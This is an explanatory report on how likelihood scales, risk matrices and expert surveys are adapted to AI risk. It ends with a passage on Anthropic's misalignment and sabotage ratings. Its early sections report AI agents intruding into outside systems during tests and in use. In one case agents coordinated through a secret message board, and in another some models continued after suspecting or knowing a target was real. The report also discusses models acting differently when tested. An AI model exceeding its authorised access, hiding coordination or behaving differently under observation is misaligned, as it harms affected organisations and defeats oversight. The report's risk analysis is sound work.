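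Counting more broadly raises the rate. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In a statement quoted in El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة*, OpenAI stressed that a notice does not mean that agents breached a system or saw private information. The same article reports that an outside security firm, Asymmetric Security, counted 55 organisations whose data OpenAI's agents had accessed between March and September, though some of that data was public. OpenAI alone had from one to dozens of incidents in 2026, depending on what counts as an incident. All of these counts lead to a rating of "anticipated" because that category has no upper limit.

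The rate also comes from tests rather than ordinary use. Developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A scenario described only as "an AI agent enters an outside system" would combine testing and ordinary use, which have very different risks.

### Per run or per year?

Anthropic's three incidents look common or extremely rare depending on the unit of exposure. The next table assumes, for illustration, that each run involved 100 calls to the model and that Anthropic tested 12 models. The last column shows the category an analyst would choose by looking up the rate in the Department of Energy's table without checking the unit.

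| Unit | Exposure | Incidents per unit | Apparent category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call (query) | 14.1 million | 0.0000002 | Beyond extremely unlikely |
| Agent run | 141,006 | 0.00002 | Extremely unlikely |
| Model | 12 | 0.25 | Anticipated |
| Developer-year | 1.5 | 2 | Anticipated |

Only the last row fits the Department's table, which uses frequencies per year. The other rows are correct as rates, but an analyst has to multiply them by the number of calls, runs or models per year before choosing a category. Butler and Finelli made a similar conversion. At ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours is a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

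Converting a probability per run into a yearly frequency can make good test results much less reassuring. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 test runs without a dangerous action. By the rule of three, the probability of a dangerous action is at most about 1 in 10,000 per run. If customers then start a million runs a year, that bound allows up to about 100 dangerous actions a year. To show that the rate is below one per 100 years, the developer would need about 300 million clean runs.

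The right unit depends on the decision. Someone about to start a single run needs to know the risk per run, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk over the whole time it is in use. A government may care about the total yearly risk from all developers, which grows as more companies build agents even if each agent becomes somewhat safer.

### Why a clean AI record proves less

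The rule of three assumes that the probability stays the same from trial to trial, that the trials are independent, and that somebody notices every event. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

Developers often replace a model within months. Half a year without a failure can rule out only frequencies above six per year, and a strict analyst would restart the count with each new model. Combining the records of successive models gives a longer history, but it helps only if the models are similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modern AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

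Anthropic's incidents show that an average over several models can be misleading. The earliest happened in April 2026. If the review covered all tests since February 2025, there were no incidents in the first 14 months and three in the next four. That averages two per year over the whole period, but about nine per year over the last four months. Three incidents are too few to prove a trend, though more capable models may well have been better at getting into outside systems.

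AI models change, and so do the ways people use them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what advanced systems can do depends on context, prompts and connected tools. A year of safe conversations is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave once a customer has given it a company's email account and permission to make payments.

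Runs may not be independent either. Copies of a model share its flaws, so an unusual situation that leads one copy to do something dangerous will probably affect others. Copies can also influence each other. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident focused on how OpenAI's agents had collaborated through a secret message board. Suppose a developer completes 10,000 clean runs in 100 groups, and all the runs in a group would succeed or fail together. The runs then count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 percent per group, not 0.03 percent per run.

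A model may also act differently if it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's incidents, one model concluded that a target was real and stopped. Another considered that possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The oldest of the three recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. Believing that nothing was real probably made the models more dangerous in these incidents than they would be in ordinary use. Conversely, if a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, its clean test record would overstate its safety.

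Finally, a record can show no failures because nobody looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they accept a report of zero events. In June 2026, Anthropic would have counted no intrusions, although the first had happened in April, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed either. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, months after they happened, including two it rated "critical". If a developer detects only a fraction d of failures, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn), so a developer that catches one failure in ten needs a record ten times as long to support the same rating.

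### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since no AI developer has 30,000 system-years of experience, a rating of "extremely unlikely" has to come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why analysts cannot simply adopt the probability such an argument gives. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, they also have to include the case where it is not:

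P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a safety team calculates that a failure has a probability of one in a million per year. The argument behind that figure has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the probability of the failure is 1 in 1,000 per year. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This moves the failure from the top edge of "beyond extremely unlikely" to well inside the next category up, "extremely unlikely". More than 90 percent of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

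A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, though many of these were probably too small to affect a conclusion.

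Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its background theory, its model of the particular problem, and its calculations, all of which must be adequate. The theory might be that an AI system that cannot do something in tests cannot do it in use. The model might be a list of the ways the system could cause harm, and the calculation would combine their probabilities. If an analyst is 95 percent confident in the theory, 90 percent confident in the list and 99 percent confident in the arithmetic, the argument has about a 15 percent chance of being unsound. For most AI scenarios the arithmetic is simple, so the doubt is mainly about the theory and the list.

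One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning would lower an estimate close to 100 percent.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could be acceptable. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two such arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and in the example above this possibility would add only 10⁻⁷ to the total. But arguments from the same safety team may share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If the second argument is flawed in one of every ten cases where the first is, the possibility that both are flawed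 adds 10⁻⁶, as much as the original calculation, and the total is about two in a million. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software. Programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several versions improves reliability much less than independence would predict.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Physicists face this problem too. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in the debate over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The paper concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. For AI, two analysts could agree on every safeguard's reliability and still reach ratings two categories apart, because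 one thinks a system whose safeguards fail would usually do something minor and the other thinks it would often do something catastrophic.

### Could anyone have rated the intrusions correctly beforehand?

It is fairer to judge a rating by what an analyst could have known at the start of 2026, because after an event it is easy to pick the scenario that came true and criticise people for not rating it higher. By then, Anthropic had run its cybersecurity tests for about 11 months with no known intrusion. The rule of three puts the upper bound at about three intrusions per year. Using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an analyst with no other information would have given even odds of an intrusion in the next 11 months. The analyst therefore had no reason, from this record, to rate the scenario below "anticipated".

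An analyst could have argued for a lower rating because the test environments were supposed to have no internet access. Suppose this argument gave a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, but there was a 5 percent chance that the isolation was faulty, and a 50 percent chance of an intrusion each year if it was. The total would be about 0.025 per year, which is "anticipated". With a 1 percent chance of faulty isolation, the rating would have been "unlikely". These numbers are invented, and are hard to choose impartially after the incidents, so the example shows only that fairly modest doubts about the isolation would have been enough to change the rating.

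The scenario was plausible at the time. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues used unauthorised access to sensitive information as an example of a risk to assess. OpenAI also missed several warning signs in the weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), although warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight.

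### What a rating can still claim

People have to decide whether to build and release AI systems before those systems have long track records, and refusing to estimate a risk does not remove it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives this answer to critics who want objective probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to base probabilities on experts' qualitative judgments, and choosing to do nothing also requires a judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate precise probabilities for novel AI failures, but think analysts can still place these failures in probability bands an order of magnitude wide if they record their evidence and assumptions.

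Analysts can sometimes compare scenarios without knowing any frequencies. If an AI system can take control of a power grid only after it has left its test environment, taking control cannot be more frequent than leaving. Dividing a scenario into steps also shows which steps have been observed. Since 2026, analysts have had some evidence about how often agents leave test environments, but none about how often a system that has left would take control of critical infrastructure. An analyst who gives both steps the same likelihood rating should say which rating rests on observed cases and which on judgment.

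This reply supports ratings that separate a well-supported scenario from a speculative one, or a frequent failure from a rare one. It gives much less support for separating 1 in 100,000 per year from 1 in 10 million, because no available record could show the difference, and even a small chance that the argument is wrong would matter more than the gap between the two rates.

A defensible rating for the intrusion scenario in early 2026 might have been: "Unlikely, at less than 1 in 100 per developer-year, if the test environment has no outside connection. The record alone rules out only rates above about three per year." A manager who read this would have known to check whether the environment had an outside connection.

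## How have likelihood scales and matrices been adapted to AI?

Likelihood scales and matrices adapted to AI differ most in what they rate. Koessler and Schuett proposed a matrix for catastrophes or their causes. Wisakanto and colleagues rate single chains of events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about whole areas of risk, such as false information. Many leading AI companies instead rate the model itself by what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' safety policies, which typically contain such ratings.

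| Design | What people rate | Unit | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority matrix | A catastrophe or one of its causes | Likelihood category for a stated period | Forecasts, or a review of controls | A priority for action |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A chain of events ending in a given level of harm | Probability over one or more years | Tests, models and judgment for each step | A risk level from 0 to 9 |
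| Expert survey | A whole area of risk | Chance of each severity level over five years | Expert judgment | A ranking of risks |
| Capability threshold | An AI model | Level of capability, with no likelihood | Capability tests | Safeguards the company should have |

### Relying less on likelihood

Koessler and Schuett thought that likelihood estimates for the worst AI catastrophes might be highly speculative, so they suggested ways to make a risk matrix depend less on those estimates.

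One proposal is to give consequence more weight than likelihood. It would add a "global" category above "catastrophic", because an earlier AI risk matrix used "catastrophic" for harms as small as one death. A global catastrophe in the third-highest likelihood category could then have top priority, while a "major" harm in the highest likelihood category would have only the second-highest priority. This limits the damage if a company underestimates the likelihood of a disaster. However, if most of the scenarios a company worries about are global, nearly all of them will have top priority, and the matrix will not help it choose among them.

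A company could also rate the sources of a catastrophe. It would rate the risk that users get past each of the safeguards on its model, rather than the risk of "a terrorist attack with a novel pathogen". The likelihood is easier to estimate this way, because testers can measure how often they get past a safeguard but can't measure how often terrorists start pandemics. Severity is harder to rate, because getting past a safeguard causes harm only if something else follows. Splitting a risk also lowers the rating of each part, so Koessler and Schuett want a company to describe all its sources in similar detail.

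Their most radical suggestion is to replace likelihood with **vulnerability**, which a company would rate "high", "medium" or "low", mainly by how well its controls work but possibly also by how quickly the harm would unfold. A company can inspect its controls today, but it may have to wait decades to learn whether a likelihood rating was right. However, a system with no protection against an attack that nobody would attempt would still rate as highly vulnerable, so a company that ranked risks this way could spend money on the wrong defences.

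Saeri and colleagues also had experts rate how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 percent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Vulnerability ratings may therefore be more reliable for identifying the most vulnerable groups than for ranking the rest.

Other adaptations add a third factor. Koessler and Schuett mention researchers who have applied failure modes and effects analysis to AI. In the traditional version of this method, engineers score how likely a failure is, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. If each score runs from 1 to 4, the product can take only 16 different values between 1 and 64. A very likely, catastrophic failure that everyone would detect scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, less than a fairly likely, fairly severe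 one that is slightly harder to detect, at 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Detecting a failure helps only if someone can still stop it, but the formula gives easily detected failures a lower score even when nobody can. The scores are also ordinal, so their product has no clear meaning.

### A scale from 0 to 9

Wisakanto and colleagues kept likelihood and tried to make it easier to estimate. They adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a numerical method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use, for AI and built a spreadsheet to guide assessors through it.

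An assessor starts with one aspect of an AI system, such as its planning ability, knowledge of biology or internet access, and asks what harm would become possible if this aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The harm can come from competence, such as planning a cyberattack very well, or from incompetence, such as mismanaging a nuclear plant because the system misunderstands how the plant works.

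The assessor then describes a chain of events that leads from the system to the harm, and rates the severity of the harm and the probability of the whole chain. Severity has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". Likelihood levels 1 to 8 each span a factor of ten, and level 0 is for practically impossible events. The table shows the risk level for each combination of severity and likelihood, using deaths to measure severity.

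| Probability in the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
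| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assessor has to state the period because it can change the rating. An event with a 3 percent chance each year is in the second row over one year, but over five years its chance is about 14 percent, which puts it in the top row.

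### One scenario through the table

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario's probability into parts, such as the chance that the system has a capability, the chance that someone misuses the capability if the system has it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Suppose an assessor considers this scenario: "Within a year, an attacker uses the AI system to shut down a power grid during severe cold, and between 700 and 40,000 people die." The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

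| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system is capable of helping to plan a working attack | 0.5 |
| An attacker tries to use it for one during the year | 0.2 |
| The attacker gets past the system's safeguards | 0.3 |
| The attack cuts off power for several days | 0.02 |
| Between 700 and 40,000 people die | 0.1 |

Multiplying these gives 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000, so the scenario has a risk level of 3.

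The safeguard figure could come from an exercise in which testers got past the safeguards in 30 percent of their attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar result as an example of evidence for one step, and tell assessors to consider how many opportunities each step has to happen. A real attacker can try more than once, and with ten independent attempts, the chance of getting past the safeguards at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. This raises the probability of the whole scenario to about 1 in 5,100 and the risk level to 4.

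The same attack could kill fewer people or many more, so the assessor can also rate other outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance that the power cut kills between 20 and 700 people, that outcome has a probability of about 1 in 1,700 and a risk level of 3. If there is a 0.2 percent chance that it kills more than 40,000, that outcome has a probability of about 1 in 260,000 and a risk level of 4. The spreadsheet shows the highest level for each group of aspects, so the attack has a risk level of 4.

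The exercise shows the assessor which estimates affect the level. Improving the safeguards so that ten attempts succeed only 10 percent of the time would lower the main scenario back to 3, but putting the attacker's chance of trying at 30 percent instead of 20 would not change the level.

The assessor has to record the evidence, the main assumptions and how much the result depends on them. If several people assess the system, they first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons wherever their estimates differ widely. They do not have to agree, but the team must report the highest remaining estimate.

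### How well the scale works

The severity scale largely fixes one of the worst faults of the older matrices, their open-ended top category. Its highest level starts at 500 million deaths, and the world's population is only about 16 times that. The levels below it are wide, though. Wisakanto and colleagues set the boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, so each of these levels spans a larger factor than the one before it. Level 2 spans a factor of 35 (20 to 700 deaths), and level 5 spans a factor of about 140 (3.5 million to 500 million).

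Such wide levels can still cause rank reversal. An 11 percent chance of 800 deaths is risk level 7, with an expected loss of 88 deaths. A 0.09 percent chance of 400 million deaths is only level 6, although its expected loss is 360,000 deaths, about 4,000 times as many.

Likelihood has little effect at the top of the severity scale. A scenario that could kill 500 million people has a risk level of 9 if its probability is above 1 in 100, and 6 if it is 1 in 50 million. A 5 percent chance of killing 1,000 people is also rated 6. Koessler and Schuett similarly suggested giving consequence more weight. Limiting the effect of likelihood also makes sense because the evidence for very low probabilities is weak.

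The likelihood scale has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor who estimates one in a billion must choose a neighbouring level. For a global catastrophe, the higher level leads to a rating of 6 and the lower one, level 0, to a rating of 0. The examples for level 0 are impossibilities such as a perpetual motion machine, so a cautious assessor would choose the higher level. That choice is in line with the Department of Energy's rule against excluding operational accidents on frequency alone.

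Some of the scale's reference examples are at the wrong level. Wisakanto and colleagues list familiar events to help assessors calibrate their estimates, and they give "rolling two 6s on two six-sided dice three times in a row" as an example of a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 chance. The actual chance is (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower. They also list a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, when it is more than ten times rarer. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the dice example would overestimate the likelihood by a factor of at least 20.

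The severity scale has similar problems when a scenario causes financial losses instead of deaths. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 equate one death with $10 million of damage, but level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. A $100 billion loss is therefore at level 4, while the 10,000 deaths it equals at the usual rate are at level 3. The $40 billion may be a misprint. The figures for job losses almost certainly contain one, since level 4 starts at 12 million people and level 5 at 15,000.

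Reporting the highest estimate also makes results depend on the size of the team. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to choose the right likelihood level, one level too high or one level too low. A single assessor's estimate would be too high a third of the time, but the highest of five independent estimates would be too high 87 percent of the time. Discussion should remove some of these errors. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the rule to avoid underestimating risks, which is reasonable for catastrophes. But it makes comparisons between systems unreliable if one company uses two assessors and another uses ten.

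Reporting the highest level for a group of scenarios has the opposite weakness. A system with one level-4 scenario gets the same summary as one with 30, although the second is probably more dangerous. The spreadsheet also produces a table showing the number of scenarios in each cell, which readers can use to tell the two systems apart.

Wisakanto and colleagues say the ratings may not be perfectly reproducible and that their quality depends on the assessors' competence and independence. The spreadsheet was an early test version in 2025, and they postponed studying whether different assessors reach consistent ratings.

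### Dividing 100 points between five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread their uncertainty over the severity scale instead of choosing one cell. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a Delphi study, in which people give anonymous ratings, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

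For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among "negligible", "minor", "substantial", "severe" and "catastrophic" harm over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments continue their existing practices and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

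Harm counted as "catastrophic" if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
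| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

With existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five risks remained above 10 percent and all 24 were at 5 percent or more. For AI misalignment, the average estimate fell by about 8 percentage points, to 9 percent.

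This format avoids several faults of a matrix. An expert who expects an accident to be usually harmless but occasionally disastrous can give points to both outcomes. Experts don't have to decide what "unlikely" means, and no category boundary makes a 9 percent chance look very different from an 11 percent chance. The format is less suited to very rare events, because an expert who uses whole points can give a catastrophe a chance of 0 or 1 percent but not 1 in 10,000.

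The percentages are more informative than the average severity scores, which have the old problem of treating the five levels as equally spaced. A risk averages 3 if experts put all their points on "substantial", but also if they put half on "negligible" and half on "catastrophic", although only the second risk might kill a million people. In the table, dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same average severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

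The results also depend on what counts as catastrophic. The survey's threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion equates one death with $100,000, whereas most levels of Wisakanto and colleagues' scale equate it with $10 million. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the survey, so some of the experts' high percentages may reflect financial losses. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion now have no category, since "severe" stops at $10 billion.

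Each risk covers many possible events, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had different disasters in mind. The risks also overlap, so their percentages cannot be added. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If all the catastrophes were the same event, the chance of at least one would be about 21.5 percent. If they were independent, 18 risks at 10 percent each would already make it 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this overall figure.

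The "existing practices" future includes whatever safeguards organisations already use, so it is not an unmitigated rating in the Department of Energy's sense. The description of pragmatic efforts was deliberately brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent shows that they expected some such efforts to help, but not which ones.

More basically, the experts may not be good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but for a much worse catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people. The experts disagreed most about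 the chance of catastrophic harm, which matters most for setting priorities.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capability levels describe what a model could help someone do, or do by itself. They resemble the categories in a risk matrix, but they don't indicate how often harm will result. A weaker model below a threshold can therefore cause frequent small accidents while a model above it never hurts anyone.

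A company that uses thresholds tests its model for a dangerous capability, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. If the result reaches the threshold, the company needs safeguards of a specified strength. Stelling and colleagues think it should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put those safeguards in place. Like these thresholds, the Department of Energy's 25 rem guideline applies however likely or unlikely the accident is.

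This is practical for new technology because a company can test what a model does today. However, a model may fail a test of a capability it has because the testers used poor prompts or gave it too little time, so Wisakanto and colleagues treat test results as a minimum estimate of what a system can do. They also criticise company policies for using a few coarse categories and concentrating on a narrow set of threats.

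Likelihood still matters in deciding where to put the threshold and how strong the safeguards must be. In an invented example, a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It expects 100 serious attempts a year with a model above the threshold, and it expects 1 in 100 of the attempts that get past the safeguards to succeed. If the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per year, which is 100 times the company's limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

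Stelling and colleagues want companies to make this reasoning explicit by expressing the maximum risk they accept as a probability and severity of harm. They scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, and none reached 25 percent for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

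The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also come from earlier work led by one of the study's authors, and a company that rejected that approach would score badly for it. But the finding about tolerances does not depend much on the scoring. If a company never says how much risk it accepts, outsiders can only infer this from the safeguards it chooses.

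Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This comparison replaces an absolute likelihood, and it can stay the same while the danger grows. If every company releases models only slightly riskier than the last one on the market, each release may look like a small change, even after the total risk has doubled.

### What standards and laws ask for

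IEC 31010:2019, a general international standard for risk assessment techniques, includes the consequence/likelihood matrix, and Koessler and Schuett based their description of the matrix on that standard. According to Saeri and colleagues, the ISO 31000 standard advises organisations to set priorities by impact weighted by likelihood, which is close to expected loss and which a matrix only approximates.

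Standards written for AI leave companies more freedom. Wisakanto and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework focus on an organisation's processes and tend to defer to its priorities instead of requiring it to quantify risk. A company could follow such processes carefully and still rate a catastrophe "unlikely" without giving a probability.

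The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. A draft of the Code had separate provisions for analysing systemic risks and for deciding whether they were acceptable, and Wisakanto and colleagues offered their method as a way to meet both.

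California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. If a company promised to pause when the estimated chance of a defined disaster exceeded 1 in 10,000 per year, a regulator could check compliance, at least by asking to see the estimate. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" would be much harder to break, so a company that fears fines has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

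## What do AI developers mean by "very low" and "low" misalignment risk?

Anthropic rates the risk that its own models will help cause a catastrophe in words such as "very low" and "low". It bases these ratings on long written arguments, whereas a nuclear analyst would calculate a frequency and look it up in a table. Readers can therefore examine the reasoning, but they have little indication of how large a risk each rating represents. This became more important in August 2026, when the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

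### Four ratings in ten months

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot was practice for more capable models, and Anthropic did not yet rely on it to comply with its safety policy.

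In February 2026, Anthropic published the first edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which it expected to publish every three to six months. It gave the same rating for sabotage in a separate February report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. The second edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, focused on two later models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

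| Published | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, mainly by Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

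The April rating shows range compression. Anthropic said it thought the risk had gone up and that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, but it kept the category at "very low". Someone who followed only the category would not have seen a change until August.

The risk may also have risen between the first two ratings. In the pilot, Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It warned that the risk could increase substantially if any one of its main reasons for reassurance became substantially weaker. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. One of the original reasons had become much weaker, but the rating was worded almost identically. Better safeguards or stronger evidence about the model's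 goals could have made up the difference, but readers cannot tell from the rating whether they did.

### Is there a number behind the word?

Anthropic gave no precise probability in the pilot because it did not think the routes to catastrophe were understood well enough for people to agree on one. It still settled on "very low", much as Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility" while their private odds ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Without individual estimates from Anthropic's staff, a reader cannot tell whether they disagreed less than Kent's colleagues did.

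The February summary rates four threats, again without probabilities.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

It is unclear how many levels this scale has. "Very low but not negligible" sounds like a higher rating than "very low", which would make automated research the smallest of the four risks. It could also be the same rating, with "not negligible" added as a reminder. Right after the table, Anthropic calls all four risks "low", including the three it rated "very low".

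Others have also used the two words loosely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes automated research as staying at "low" in August, although the February table listed it as "very low". The blogger may have relied on the summary sentence or a later revision.

The size of the harm is not fixed either. In February, Anthropic said it used "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53, in separate documents.

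For sabotage, the harm is itself a change in probability. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its likelihood by half or more. The size of that increase depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 percent chance that a model's sabotage has this effect. If the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, the sabotage would raise it to 15 percent, so the model adds 1 percent of 5 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the chance was 0.1 percent, the model adds only 1 in 200,000. Two readers could therefore agree about the model and still differ a hundredfold about the risk it adds, because they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is without the sabotage.

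The February summary also gives no time period for its ratings. A risk of 1 in 1,000 could apply to the months until the next edition, to the time a model is in use, or to all later consequences of what the model does now. The last reading may be closest to what Anthropic means, since sabotage today could contribute to a catastrophe years later, but it makes the ratings hard to compare with any yearly scale.

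Anthropic wants each assessment to address both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each added a 1 in 1,000 risk, the absolute risk would be about 1 in 100. But the summary table has only one rating for each threat, so someone who reads only the table can't tell which risk it describes.

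### How the August argument works

Anthropic based its August misalignment assessment on eight numbered claims, nearly all of which contain a likelihood word or a level of harm. The claims fit together as a calculation that uses words instead of figures.

The calculation first separates out two risks that the main argument does not cover. A model might cause a catastrophe by a route outside the eight pathways that Anthropic examines, and Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Someone might also deliberately engineer a misaligned model, and Claim 8 is that this risk is low. The main argument covers misalignment that arises unintentionally and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. The eight listed in February include poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions within major governments.

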